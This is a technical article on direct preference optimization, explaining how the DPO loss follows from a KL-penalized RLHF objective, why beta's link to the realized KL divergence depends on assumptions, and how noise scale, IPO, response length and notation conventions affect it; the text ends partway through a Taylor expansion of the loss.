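# Nominal and realized KL regularization in direct preference optimization

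## How the DPO loss is derived from a KL-penalized objective

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a separate model to score responses and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. DPO skips both steps. It spread quickly, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used it or one of its variants.

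The DPO loss contains a coefficient, beta. The usual explanation is that beta controls how far the tuned model moves from the model it started as, with a larger beta keeping it closer. This explanation rests on a short derivation of the DPO loss from the RLHF objective. The derivation is mathematically sound, but it relies on assumptions that a real training run may not meet.

### Policies, preference pairs and KL divergence

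In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy because, given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ and samples one. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model that training starts from and that the tuned model should stay close to. It has usually already had supervised fine-tuning on example answers. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ ($w$ for winner, $l$ for loser).

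For a single response, the natural way to compare the two models is the log-ratio, $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is 0 where the models agree and 0.69 where the tuned model has doubled the response's probability. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of this log-ratio over responses that the tuned model itself produces:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

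With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Swapping the two models gives the forward KL, an average over responses that the reference policy produces:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The two KL directions can differ greatly. Suppose the reference policy gives some odd response once in a million tries, and after tuning the model gives it one time in ten. That response alone adds about 1.15 nats to the KL in the first formula, because the tuned model often produces it. It adds practically nothing to the forward KL, because the reference policy almost never does. If tuning instead suppresses a response that used to be common, that response adds noticeably to the forward KL but very little to the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the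 customary labels "mode-seeking" for the direction used in RLHF, also known as reverse KL, since it tolerates a policy that concentrates on a few good responses, and "mode-covering" for forward KL.

In work on RLHF or DPO, "the KL" without qualification nearly always means the reverse KL. Estimating it requires sampling responses from the tuned model and averaging the log-ratio over them.

### The objective and its solution

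RLHF proceeds in two stages. It first fits a reward model $r(x, y)$, which scores responses, to human preferences. Then it adjusts the policy, commonly with an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO), to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

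where $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of prompts and lambda is a positive number. Many papers write beta for this coefficient too.

The KL penalty is older than RLHF on large models. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) traces it to 2017 work by Jaques and colleagues, who used the term "conservative fine-tuning". *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) added it to keep the policy from moving too far from the initial model. The penalty is used mainly because a learned reward model has errors, which a policy that maximizes the learned score alone may exploit (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Rafailov and colleagues explain that the reward model is accurate only on text like that in its training comparisons, and that the penalty keeps the policy near such text. They add that it preserves the variety of the model's answers.

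The objective subtracts lambda units of reward for each nat of KL divergence, so more divergence improves the objective whenever it raises expected reward by more than the added penalty. Rafailov and colleagues call the problem "KL-constrained", which can mislead newcomers because the objective does not cap the divergence at a chosen value.

The problem has an exact solution, which one can find for each prompt separately. Define a new distribution

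$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$, the normalizing constant, makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for $r$ and putting the result back into the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \lambda \log Z(x) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

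The term with $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy. The remaining term is a KL divergence with a minus sign. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is $\pi^*$.

The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference policy's probability times the exponential of the reward divided by lambda, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A large lambda keeps the exponential multipliers near 1 and the optimal policy close to the reference policy, while a small lambda can make the multipliers very large or close to zero. A response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

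Computing this optimum directly is infeasible for a language model because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write. RLHF avoids computing the sum by using reinforcement learning, and DPO does so with algebra.

### From rewards to a loss on preference pairs

Annotators supply choices between responses, and the reward has to come out of those. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the chance that someone prefers one response to another a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

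$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each is chosen 50% of the time. With a reward difference of 1, the higher-reward response is chosen 73% of the time, and with a difference of 3, 95% of the time. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes neither these percentages nor the optimal policy. In the optimal policy, the constant multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels.

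The trick in DPO is to read the closed-form solution backwards. The formula for $\pi^*$ turns rewards into a policy, and rearranging it turns the policy into rewards:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The model uses only the difference of the two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so $\lambda \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The quantity that nobody can compute cancels, which leaves

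$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(\lambda \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)$$

where $\ell(y)$ stands for the log-ratio of a response $y$, with the optimal policy $\pi^*$ in the place of the tuned model. The difference $\Delta$ between the two log-ratios is the margin. It measures how much further the policy has shifted toward the preferred response than toward the rejected one, relative to the reference policy.

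The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the network under training, $\pi_\theta$, and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. Maximizing that probability is the same as minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \Delta_\theta)\big]$$

which is the DPO loss. Here $\Delta_\theta$ is the margin of the current network. Beta has taken lambda's place. The two are equal when the preference noise has unit scale, as in the Bradley-Terry formula above; otherwise beta is lambda divided by the noise scale, in the notation of Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. Rafailov and colleagues assume unit noise and use one letter throughout, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) remarks that the shared symbol is no accident, since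 DPO inherits it from the solution of the penalized problem.

The implicit reward of a response is beta times its log-ratio, which is why the DPO paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form is fully general. If the reference policy gives every response some probability, any reward function has exactly one equivalent of this form, and the two differ only by a constant for each prompt.

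Computing the loss for each pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each of the two responses under the tuned model and under the frozen reference policy. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, whatever the value of beta. No responses need to be generated. The KL divergence, an average over the tuned model's own responses, does not appear in the loss. The KL penalty determines the relation between reward and policy in the first step of the derivation, and the loss is built on that relation.

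### Two responses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. A has reward 1 and B has reward 0. The noise has unit scale, so beta equals lambda, and under the Bradley-Terry model 73 in 100 annotators prefer A.

At lambda 1, the closed form multiplies A's probability by $e$ and B's by 1, which after rescaling gives A a probability of 0.73 and B 0.27. The log-ratio is 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B, and weighting these by the new probabilities gives a KL divergence of 0.11 nats. The average reward is 0.73, so the objective is 0.73 − 0.11 = 0.62. The objective would be 0.50 at the reference policy and 0.31 for a policy that always answers A, whose KL divergence is 0.69 nats.

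At lambda 0.1, the multiplier for A is $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A's probability rises to 0.99995 and the KL divergence to 0.69 nats.

| Lambda (= beta) | Probability of A | Margin | KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 10 | 0.69 | 4.31 |

DPO reaches the same policies from the annotators' choices alone. With 73 votes for A and 27 for B, the average loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 0.73$, which gives $\beta\Delta = 1$. The margin $\Delta$ is therefore 1 when beta is 1, and 10 when beta is 0.1. Since A and B are the only responses and their probabilities must add up to one, the margin determines the whole policy. The usual account of beta is right in this example, because lowering beta from 1 to 0.1 on the same data raises the divergence from 0.11 to 0.69 nats.

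Even in this example, a value of beta does not correspond to one value of the KL. If the reward difference were 3 instead of 1, the optimum at lambda 1 would be 0.50 nats from the reference. The value of 0.69 is also close to the maximum in this example, because the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$ when the reference gives A half the probability. A real response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half under the reference policy, has a reference log-probability of −69, so a model that always wrote that response would be 69 nats from the reference.

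### What has to hold for beta to limit the divergence

Apart from the Bradley-Terry model itself, the link between beta and the divergence needs the following:

- Training has to reach the exact minimum of the loss. *FestDPO* (2026), a recent extension of the method, restates the standard result that DPO and the KL-penalized objective share the same optimal policy. A shared optimum fixes where training would end if it ran to completion. It leaves open where the model stands after a few passes through the data, and a few passes are what most runs consist of.
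- The network has to be able to express the optimum. The proof by Rafailov and colleagues allows the policy to be any distribution whatever, chosen independently for each prompt. A neural network shares its parameters across all prompts and responses, so a step that raises the probability of one response also moves others that no annotator compared.
- The data have to cover all the responses the tuned model may come to produce. The loss fixes only relative shifts within pairs: *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that multiplying both probabilities in a pair by the same factor leaves it unchanged.

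The original recipe partly met the coverage requirement. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling both responses in each pair from the reference policy. When the only available data came from an unknown model, they first fine-tuned a reference policy on the preferred responses to bring it closer to that model. Later practice has often departed further from the requirement. Lambert reports that the preference data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models released in 2025, paired preferred responses from a large Qwen 3 model with rejected responses from a very small one, so neither response came from the model being trained.

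Descriptions of beta tend to omit these conditions. Rafailov and colleagues call the coefficient in the penalized objective "a parameter controlling the deviation" from the reference policy, and a comment in their published code describes beta in the DPO loss as controlling the strength of the KL penalty. Lambert makes a stronger claim, that in DPO "the KL divergence is set explicitly by the β parameter", because DPO steps toward the exact optimum for the given data. His claim therefore depends on the first assumption on the list, and the example with a reward difference of 3 shows that the KL divergence also depends on the rewards.

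Some papers interpret beta in the opposite way. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) says that smaller values of beta give softer updates and "tighter anchoring to the reference distribution", and *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) treats a larger beta as stronger pressure to fit the preferences. As claims about the optimum, both contradict the derivation, in which a smaller beta weakens the penalty for departing from the reference policy. They make more sense as claims about the course of training. Beta multiplies the margin inside the loss, so a larger beta also makes the first updates larger, and a run that stops early may well end up further from the reference policy. Choosing beta to keep a model close to the reference therefore requires knowing which effect will dominate, which the derivation cannot show because it describes only the optimum.

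Nominal regularization is the closeness to the reference policy that the derivation attributes to a value of beta. Realized divergence is the KL divergence measured on responses generated by the trained model. Rafailov and colleagues measured this divergence when they tested DPO on generating positive film reviews. They trained with beta at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and every 100 steps they computed the average KL divergence from the reference policy on a set of test prompts, which gave a series of divergences for each value of beta.

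## Finding the scale on which beta is measured

The four values of beta in that experiment range from 0.05 to 5. Whether 0.05 is a light or heavy penalty depends on the unit of reward, because the KL coefficient lambda is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence. Rewards have no natural unit, and preference labels alone cannot determine one.

### Why the labels determine only a ratio

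Multiplying every reward and lambda by 10 makes the RLHF objective 10 times as large for every policy, so the same policy still maximizes it. Reward and lambda appear in the closed-form solution only as the quotient $r/\lambda$. A lambda of 0.1 is therefore a strong penalty if rewards lie between 0 and 0.01 and a weak one if they lie between 0 and 100.

The Bradley-Terry model seems to fix the unit in which rewards are measured. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, but doubling the rewards turns a difference of 1 into a difference of 2, which raises the better response's win rate from 73% to 88%. With enough votes, one could apparently estimate the size of each reward difference.

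That works only for someone who already knows how random the annotators' choices are. The formula in the previous section assumes a fixed amount of randomness. The general version has a preference-noise scale $s$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{s}\right)$$

Kruzhilov derives the formula by assuming that an annotator's personal bias adds a random error to each response's reward. If these errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with scale $s$, the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution with the same scale, which gives the formula. Annotators with a small $s$ almost always pick the higher-reward response, and those with a large $s$ choose nearly at random. Doubling both $s$ and every reward doesn't change how often annotators pick each response.

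DPO inherits this ambiguity. The optimal policy satisfies $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \lambda\Delta$, and substituting this gives

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{s}\,\Delta\right) = \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda}{s}$$

Only the ratio of lambda to $s$ appears in the DPO likelihood, so no number of labels can separate the two. In the earlier two-response example, 73% of annotators preferred A. A reward gap of 1 with noise 1 and lambda 1 explains those votes, and so does a gap of 10 with noise 10 and lambda 10. In both cases, beta is 1 and the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.73. As Kruzhilov points out, a sweep over beta cannot distinguish a change in annotator noise from a change in reward normalization.

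The same problem arises outside DPO. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a user's choices between outputs to infer how much weight that user places on each of several quality scores. Their Bradley-Terry model divides the weighted score difference by a temperature, so doubling both the weights and the temperature leaves its predictions unchanged. They remove the ambiguity by requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1.

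DPO usually fixes the scale by setting $s = 1$. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this the "unit-scale" Bradley-Terry model and describes beta as a conversion from log-ratios into units of implicit reward. One unit of reward is then the gap at which 73% of annotators agree. On this scale, a beta of 0.1 means that one nat of divergence carries a penalty equal to the reward from a quality gap on which annotators split 52.5 to 47.5. At a beta of 5, the penalty equals the reward from a gap on which more than 99% of them agree.

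### Beta as an inverse temperature

Plotted against the margin, $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ is an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% at a margin of zero with a slope of $\beta/4$, so a larger beta makes it rise more sharply. A margin of 3 nats gives a predicted preference of 95% at beta 1, 57% at beta 0.1 and 51% at beta 0.01. The curve flattens to 50% everywhere as beta approaches zero, and as beta grows without limit it becomes a step, where any positive margin gives a prediction of 100%.

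In statistical physics, a temperature divides the quantity inside an exponential, and a high temperature makes outcomes more random. Beta multiplies the margin, so it acts as an inverse temperature on the preference curve. Lambda acts as an ordinary temperature in the optimal policy, where it divides the reward, and $s$ does the same in the annotators' choices. Beta is lambda divided by $s$. This double role accounts for some confusing vocabulary. *SP2DPO*, for example, calls beta a "temperature coefficient" and also describes larger values as sharpening the decision boundary, which is what an inverse temperature does.

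Beta can therefore rise for two reasons. If lambda rises and the annotators stay the same, the optimal policy moves toward the reference. Beta also rises if the annotators become more decisive while lambda stays the same, but then the optimal policy does not move, because the votes become more lopsided by exactly enough to offset the larger beta. Raising beta on an existing dataset leaves the votes unchanged, so the optimal margin shrinks.

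*SP2DPO* analyzes the content of each preference pair beforehand to give it its own beta, because a single beta would treat a safety violation and a minor style difference as equally clear signals. In terms of the ratio, this amounts to using one lambda with a separate noise scale for each pair.

### Target margins from label agreement

Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The average DPO loss on that pair is lowest where the predicted preference equals the observed one, $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = p$, and solving for the margin gives

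$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The target margin is the log-odds of the annotators' votes divided by beta. When 75% of annotators agree, the odds are 3 to 1 and the log-odds are 1.10, so the target margin at beta 0.1 is 11 nats. At 90% agreement, the odds are 9 to 1, the log-odds are 2.20 and the target is 22 nats.

| Annotators who agree | Log-odds | Target margin, beta 1 | Target margin, beta 0.1 | Target margin, beta 0.01 |
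|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 41 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.1 | 11 | 110 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.2 | 22 | 220 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4.6 | 46 | 460 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Kruzhilov gives 0.01 to 0.2 as the standard range for beta in DPO. Over that range, the target for 75% agreement falls from 110 nats to 5.5 nats.

These margins are easier to grasp as odds. The optimal policy's odds between the two responses are the reference policy's odds multiplied by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. At beta 0.1 the exponent is 10, so a 3-to-1 preference among annotators multiplies the model's odds by $3^{10}$, or 59,049. If the reference policy was equally likely to write either response, the optimal policy would write the rejected one about once for every 59,000 times it wrote the other, even though a quarter of the annotators preferred the rejected one. At 90% agreement the factor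 is about 3.5 billion.

The KL divergence can be small even when the margin is large. In the earlier two-response example, it could not exceed 0.69 nats at any margin.

The targets for different pairs must also be consistent with each other. Margins add, so if 75% of annotators prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry model implies that 90% prefer A to C (odds of 3 times 3, or 9 to 1). If the real figure is 60%, no policy can meet all three targets, and the policy that minimizes the loss is a compromise that depends on how often each pair occurs.

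A network of limited flexibility can miss its targets even when the votes are perfectly consistent. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) construct a policy with one adjustable number $\theta$, which gives three responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and the reference policy has $\theta = 0$. Suppose nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the first response and the third. Their margin is $\theta$ and its target is $1/\beta$, so training raises $\theta$ to about $1/\beta$. The margin of the first response over the second is then about $2/\beta$, although the votes imply a target of $-1/\beta$, so the tuned model favors the first response even though annotators prefer the second. Gopalan and colleagues prove that in this setting, the tuned model's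 average reward falls below that of the reference policy when beta is large enough.

### Unanimous labels and a finite target

The last row of the table is the basis of an objection from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If every annotator prefers one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model can match this only with an infinite reward difference. In the closed form for the optimal policy, an infinite difference gives the rejected response zero probability whatever the value of lambda. They write that the KL regularization "becomes weaker and weaker the more deterministic the preferences."

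A pair with a single label is always unanimous, even if a large group of annotators would rarely be. If 80% of people would prefer the first response, a dataset with one vote on the pair still records 100% for one side or the other, and five votes are unanimous about a third of the time. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. The objection applies in full to a policy that can set each pair's margin independently and is trained without stopping early. A neural network shares parameters between pairs, so conflicting votes on similar pairs can limit the margins, and real runs stop early. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a way to curb the problem, but some of the restraint then comes from the training schedule rather than from beta.

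They argue that RLHF with a separate reward model is less exposed to this problem. The reward model would also need infinite rewards to fit unanimous labels exactly, but in practice it underfits, partly because developers regularize it. Its rewards therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty can still counterbalance them. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

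Their remedy starts from a general objective, which is to maximize some function of the preference probability minus the KL penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO and RLHF both correspond to the log-odds function, which has no upper limit. On the log-odds scale, going from 95% to 98% counts about as much as going from 50% to 73%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replace the log-odds with the probability itself and call the method identity preference optimization (IPO). A response's reward is then the average probability that annotators prefer it to another response from the policy that generated the data. That reward lies between 0 and 1, so no optimal margin can exceed $1/\lambda$.

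The loss that follows is a squared error. Let $y$ and $y'$ be two independent draws from the data-generating policy, let $\Delta(y, y')$ be the log-ratio of $y$ minus that of $y'$, and let $I$ be 1 if the annotator preferred $y$ and 0 otherwise. IPO minimizes the average of

$$\left(\Delta(y,y') - \frac{I}{\lambda}\right)^2$$

The preferred response is equally likely to be the first draw or the second. When it is first, the term is $(\Delta - 1/\lambda)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the usual margin of preferred over rejected; when it is second, the term is $\Delta^2$. The average of the two equals $(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\lambda})^2$ plus a constant, so the loss over recorded pairs is

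$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\Delta_\theta - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)^2\right]$$

At a coefficient of $\lambda = 0.1$, a pair with one label has a target margin of 5 nats, whereas its target under DPO is infinite. When votes are divided and a share $p$ of them favor the preferred response, the target is $(2p-1)/(2\lambda)$, which gives 2.5 nats at 75% agreement and 4 nats at 90%. The unit of reward is also no longer arbitrary, because reward is a probability of being preferred. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty for one nat of divergence equals 10 percentage points of that probability.

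Most papers also call this coefficient beta, but its values do not carry over from DPO. At 75% agreement, an IPO coefficient of about 0.023 gives the same 11-nat target as DPO at beta 0.1. With the same coefficients, the targets differ at other agreement rates. At 90%, IPO's target is 17.6 nats and DPO's is 22. IPO also comes in two scalings. The version above is the one in Kruzhilov's comparison of preference losses. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, uses $(\beta\Delta - \frac{1}{2})^2$, which has the same minimum but is smaller by a factor of $\beta^2$. Lowering beta enlarges the first update in Kruzhilov's version and shrinks it in the survey's, so a learning rate that suits one may fail in the other.

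The experimental support for IPO in its original paper comes from simple bandit problems, in which a policy chooses among a few actions. The survey reports that IPO avoided overfitting on these problems and DPO did not. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that IPO's KL divergence can still be unbounded when the data leave out some responses, even if the margin on the recorded pairs is finite.

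Label smoothing makes the target finite while keeping the logistic curve. Kruzhilov lists one such variant, cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023. It assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong, and its loss on a pair is lowest at a margin of $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. When $\varepsilon$ and beta are both 0.1, a single label has a target margin of about 22 nats, the same as if 90% of a large group had agreed with it.

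### How response length enters

The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, break it down token by token, which amounts to

$$\ell(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities that the tuned model and the reference policy give to token $t$ after the prompt and the earlier text. The target margin depends only on the votes and beta, so a long response can spread the same target over more tokens.

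The 11-nat target is met if the preferred response gains 5.5 nats and the rejected one loses 5.5. If each is 10 tokens long, the average token in the preferred response becomes 73% more likely. If each is 200 tokens long, a rise of 2.8% per token is enough. A beta tuned on long chat replies therefore implies much larger changes per token on a dataset of one-line answers. The change can also be uneven across tokens. If the probability of one token in the rejected response drops from 0.6 to 0.00001, that drop alone accounts for all 11 nats. Ji and Wan's method uses this unevenness by scoring each token of a rejected response and adding a penalty only where the score is unusually high.

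Differences in length within a pair also affect the margin. Suppose tuning has raised every token's log-probability by 0.05 nats in both responses, and the preferred response has 300 tokens while the rejected one has 100. The log-ratios are 15 and 5, so the margin is 10. At beta 0.1, the implicit reward difference is 1, which predicts that 73% of annotators will choose the longer response, even though the change per token is the same in both.

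SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO, drops the reference policy, subtracts a fixed target margin, and uses each response's average log-probability per token instead of the sum. Its beta therefore multiplies a much smaller number. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a coefficient of 10 on the averages is equivalent to 0.1 on the sums, so a SimPO beta does not carry over directly to DPO.

### Why a PPO coefficient is a different number

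A KL coefficient lambda of 0.1 in PPO would correspond to a beta of 0.1 in DPO if PPO used the raw output of a reward model trained with the unit-scale Bradley-Terry loss and that model fitted the votes exactly. Usually neither condition holds, and each failure changes the reward scale on which lambda is measured, so a team moving from PPO to DPO can't assume that the same value carries over.

Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work normalizes the reward model so that its scores average zero. Subtracting the average is harmless because it only shifts the rewards by a constant, but dividing the scores by their spread changes the meaning of lambda. Suppose the raw scores have a standard deviation of 4 and are divided by 4 before PPO runs with a lambda of 0.1. Multiplying the whole objective by 4 restores the raw scores and raises the coefficient to 0.4, so the matching DPO beta is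 0.4. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the same lambda of 0.1 would match a beta of 0.05.

Underfitting has a similar effect. If a regularized reward model produces score differences half as large as the log-odds of the votes, a coefficient of 0.1 on those scores restrains the policy as much as a DPO beta of 0.2.

Someone who has the reward model can work out the conversion by fitting a logistic curve on held-out pairs. The curve predicts the annotators' choices from the difference between the model's scores, as PPO would receive them. Its slope is $1/s$ in the units PPO uses, and multiplying it by the PPO coefficient gives the corresponding beta. The conversion matches the two optimal policies, but runs with matched coefficients can still end at different divergences because PPO applies its penalty to responses that the model generates during training and DPO has no such penalty.

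### Where papers put the coefficient

Rafailov and colleagues use beta for the KL coefficient, which divides the reward in the optimal policy and multiplies the margin in the loss. Other authors use beta for the reciprocal of this coefficient, so it multiplies the reward in the optimal policy.

| Role of the coefficient | Optimal policy proportional to | Implicit reward | Loss | Optimum at a larger value |
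|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of divergence | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ | $\beta\,\ell(y)$ | $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ | closer to the reference |
| Multiplier on reward | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\beta r)$ | $\ell(y)/\beta$ | $-\log\sigma(\Delta/\beta)$ | further from the reference |

Either convention works if used consistently, but Ji and Wan mix the two. Their RLHF objective uses beta as the KL coefficient and their loss multiplies the margin by beta, as in the first row of the table. Their optimal policy multiplies the reward by beta and their implicit reward divides the log-ratio by beta, as in the second row. The loss is the standard one, so the mismatch need not affect their training runs, but a reader who relied on their formula for the optimal policy would get the direction of beta backwards.

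The symbol $\tau$ also has several meanings. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use it for the KL coefficient, Kruzhilov for the gradient size below which training effectively stops, and Shen and colleagues for the randomness of a user's choices. The sign can look different too, because some authors write the loss as $\log(1 + e^{-\beta\Delta})$, which equals $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The quickest check is to see whether the coefficient multiplies or divides the margin in the loss or, better, in the code.

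### Separate coefficients for the policy and the reference

The margin contains log-probabilities from two models, and standard DPO multiplies both by beta. Kyunghyun Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, a blog post, gives each its own coefficient:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \gamma\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

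Cho's reason is that a reference policy has its own scale. Raising all its probabilities to the same power and renormalizing them leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but can greatly change the ratios between their probabilities. Cho holds that only the ranking matters, so DPO should reach much the same solution from either version, and that it cannot do so with a single coefficient. With two coefficients, one can adjust gamma to cancel the power.

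The derivation of DPO shows what this does to the optimum. With unit noise, the optimal policy becomes proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\gamma/\beta}\exp(r/\beta)$, which maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + \beta\,H(\pi) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. Setting gamma equal to beta turns the last two terms into the familiar KL penalty. Cho's version therefore splits that penalty into a reward for variety, with weight beta, and a reward for writing what the reference policy considers likely, with weight gamma.

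Suppose the reference policy favors the preferred response by 4 to 1 and 75% of annotators agree. With beta and gamma both at 0.5, the optimal policy favors it by 36 to 1, which is $3^2$ times 4. Halving gamma gives 18 to 1. Setting gamma to zero gives 9 to 1, which no longer depends on the reference policy. Cho notes that SimPO in effect sets gamma to zero.

Cho also argues that a large gamma confines learning mostly to pairs that the reference policy already ranks correctly. He shows this with a hinge loss, which is zero once the margin is wide enough, and says that the original DPO loss would likewise start very close to zero. That last claim is wrong because the logistic loss with equal coefficients starts at 0.69 for every pair, with the same slope whether or not the reference policy ranked the pair correctly. Cho's post has no experiments, so the case for a second coefficient rests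 on the algebra.

Setting gamma different from beta also changes the effect of a large beta. When annotators split evenly on everything, the optimum of standard DPO is the reference policy. With gamma below beta, the optimum is a flattened version of the reference policy, at some positive KL divergence from it. As beta rises with gamma fixed, the optimum approaches a uniform distribution over all possible responses, including gibberish.

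## What the DPO loss penalizes in place of the KL divergence

The DPO loss contains no KL term, so any pull toward the reference policy during training has to come from the way the loss depends on the margin. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, worked out what that pull consists of. They treat DPO as one of a family of offline losses, which use a fixed dataset and never sample from the model during training. Each loss in the family applies a function $f$ to beta times the margin and averages the result over the dataset's pairs:

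$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[f(\beta\Delta)\big]$$

DPO uses the logistic loss, $f(u) = \log(1+e^{-u})$. The family also includes IPO, which uses a squared loss, and SLiC, which uses the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-u)$.

### The loss near zero margin

Every margin is zero at the start of training. Near that point, a Taylor expansion approximates the loss by its value, slope and curvature at zero. For the logistic loss these are $f(0) = \log 2$, $f'(0) = -\frac{1}{2}$ and $f''(0) = \frac{1}{4}$, which gives

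$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \log 2 \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta] \;+\; \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$$

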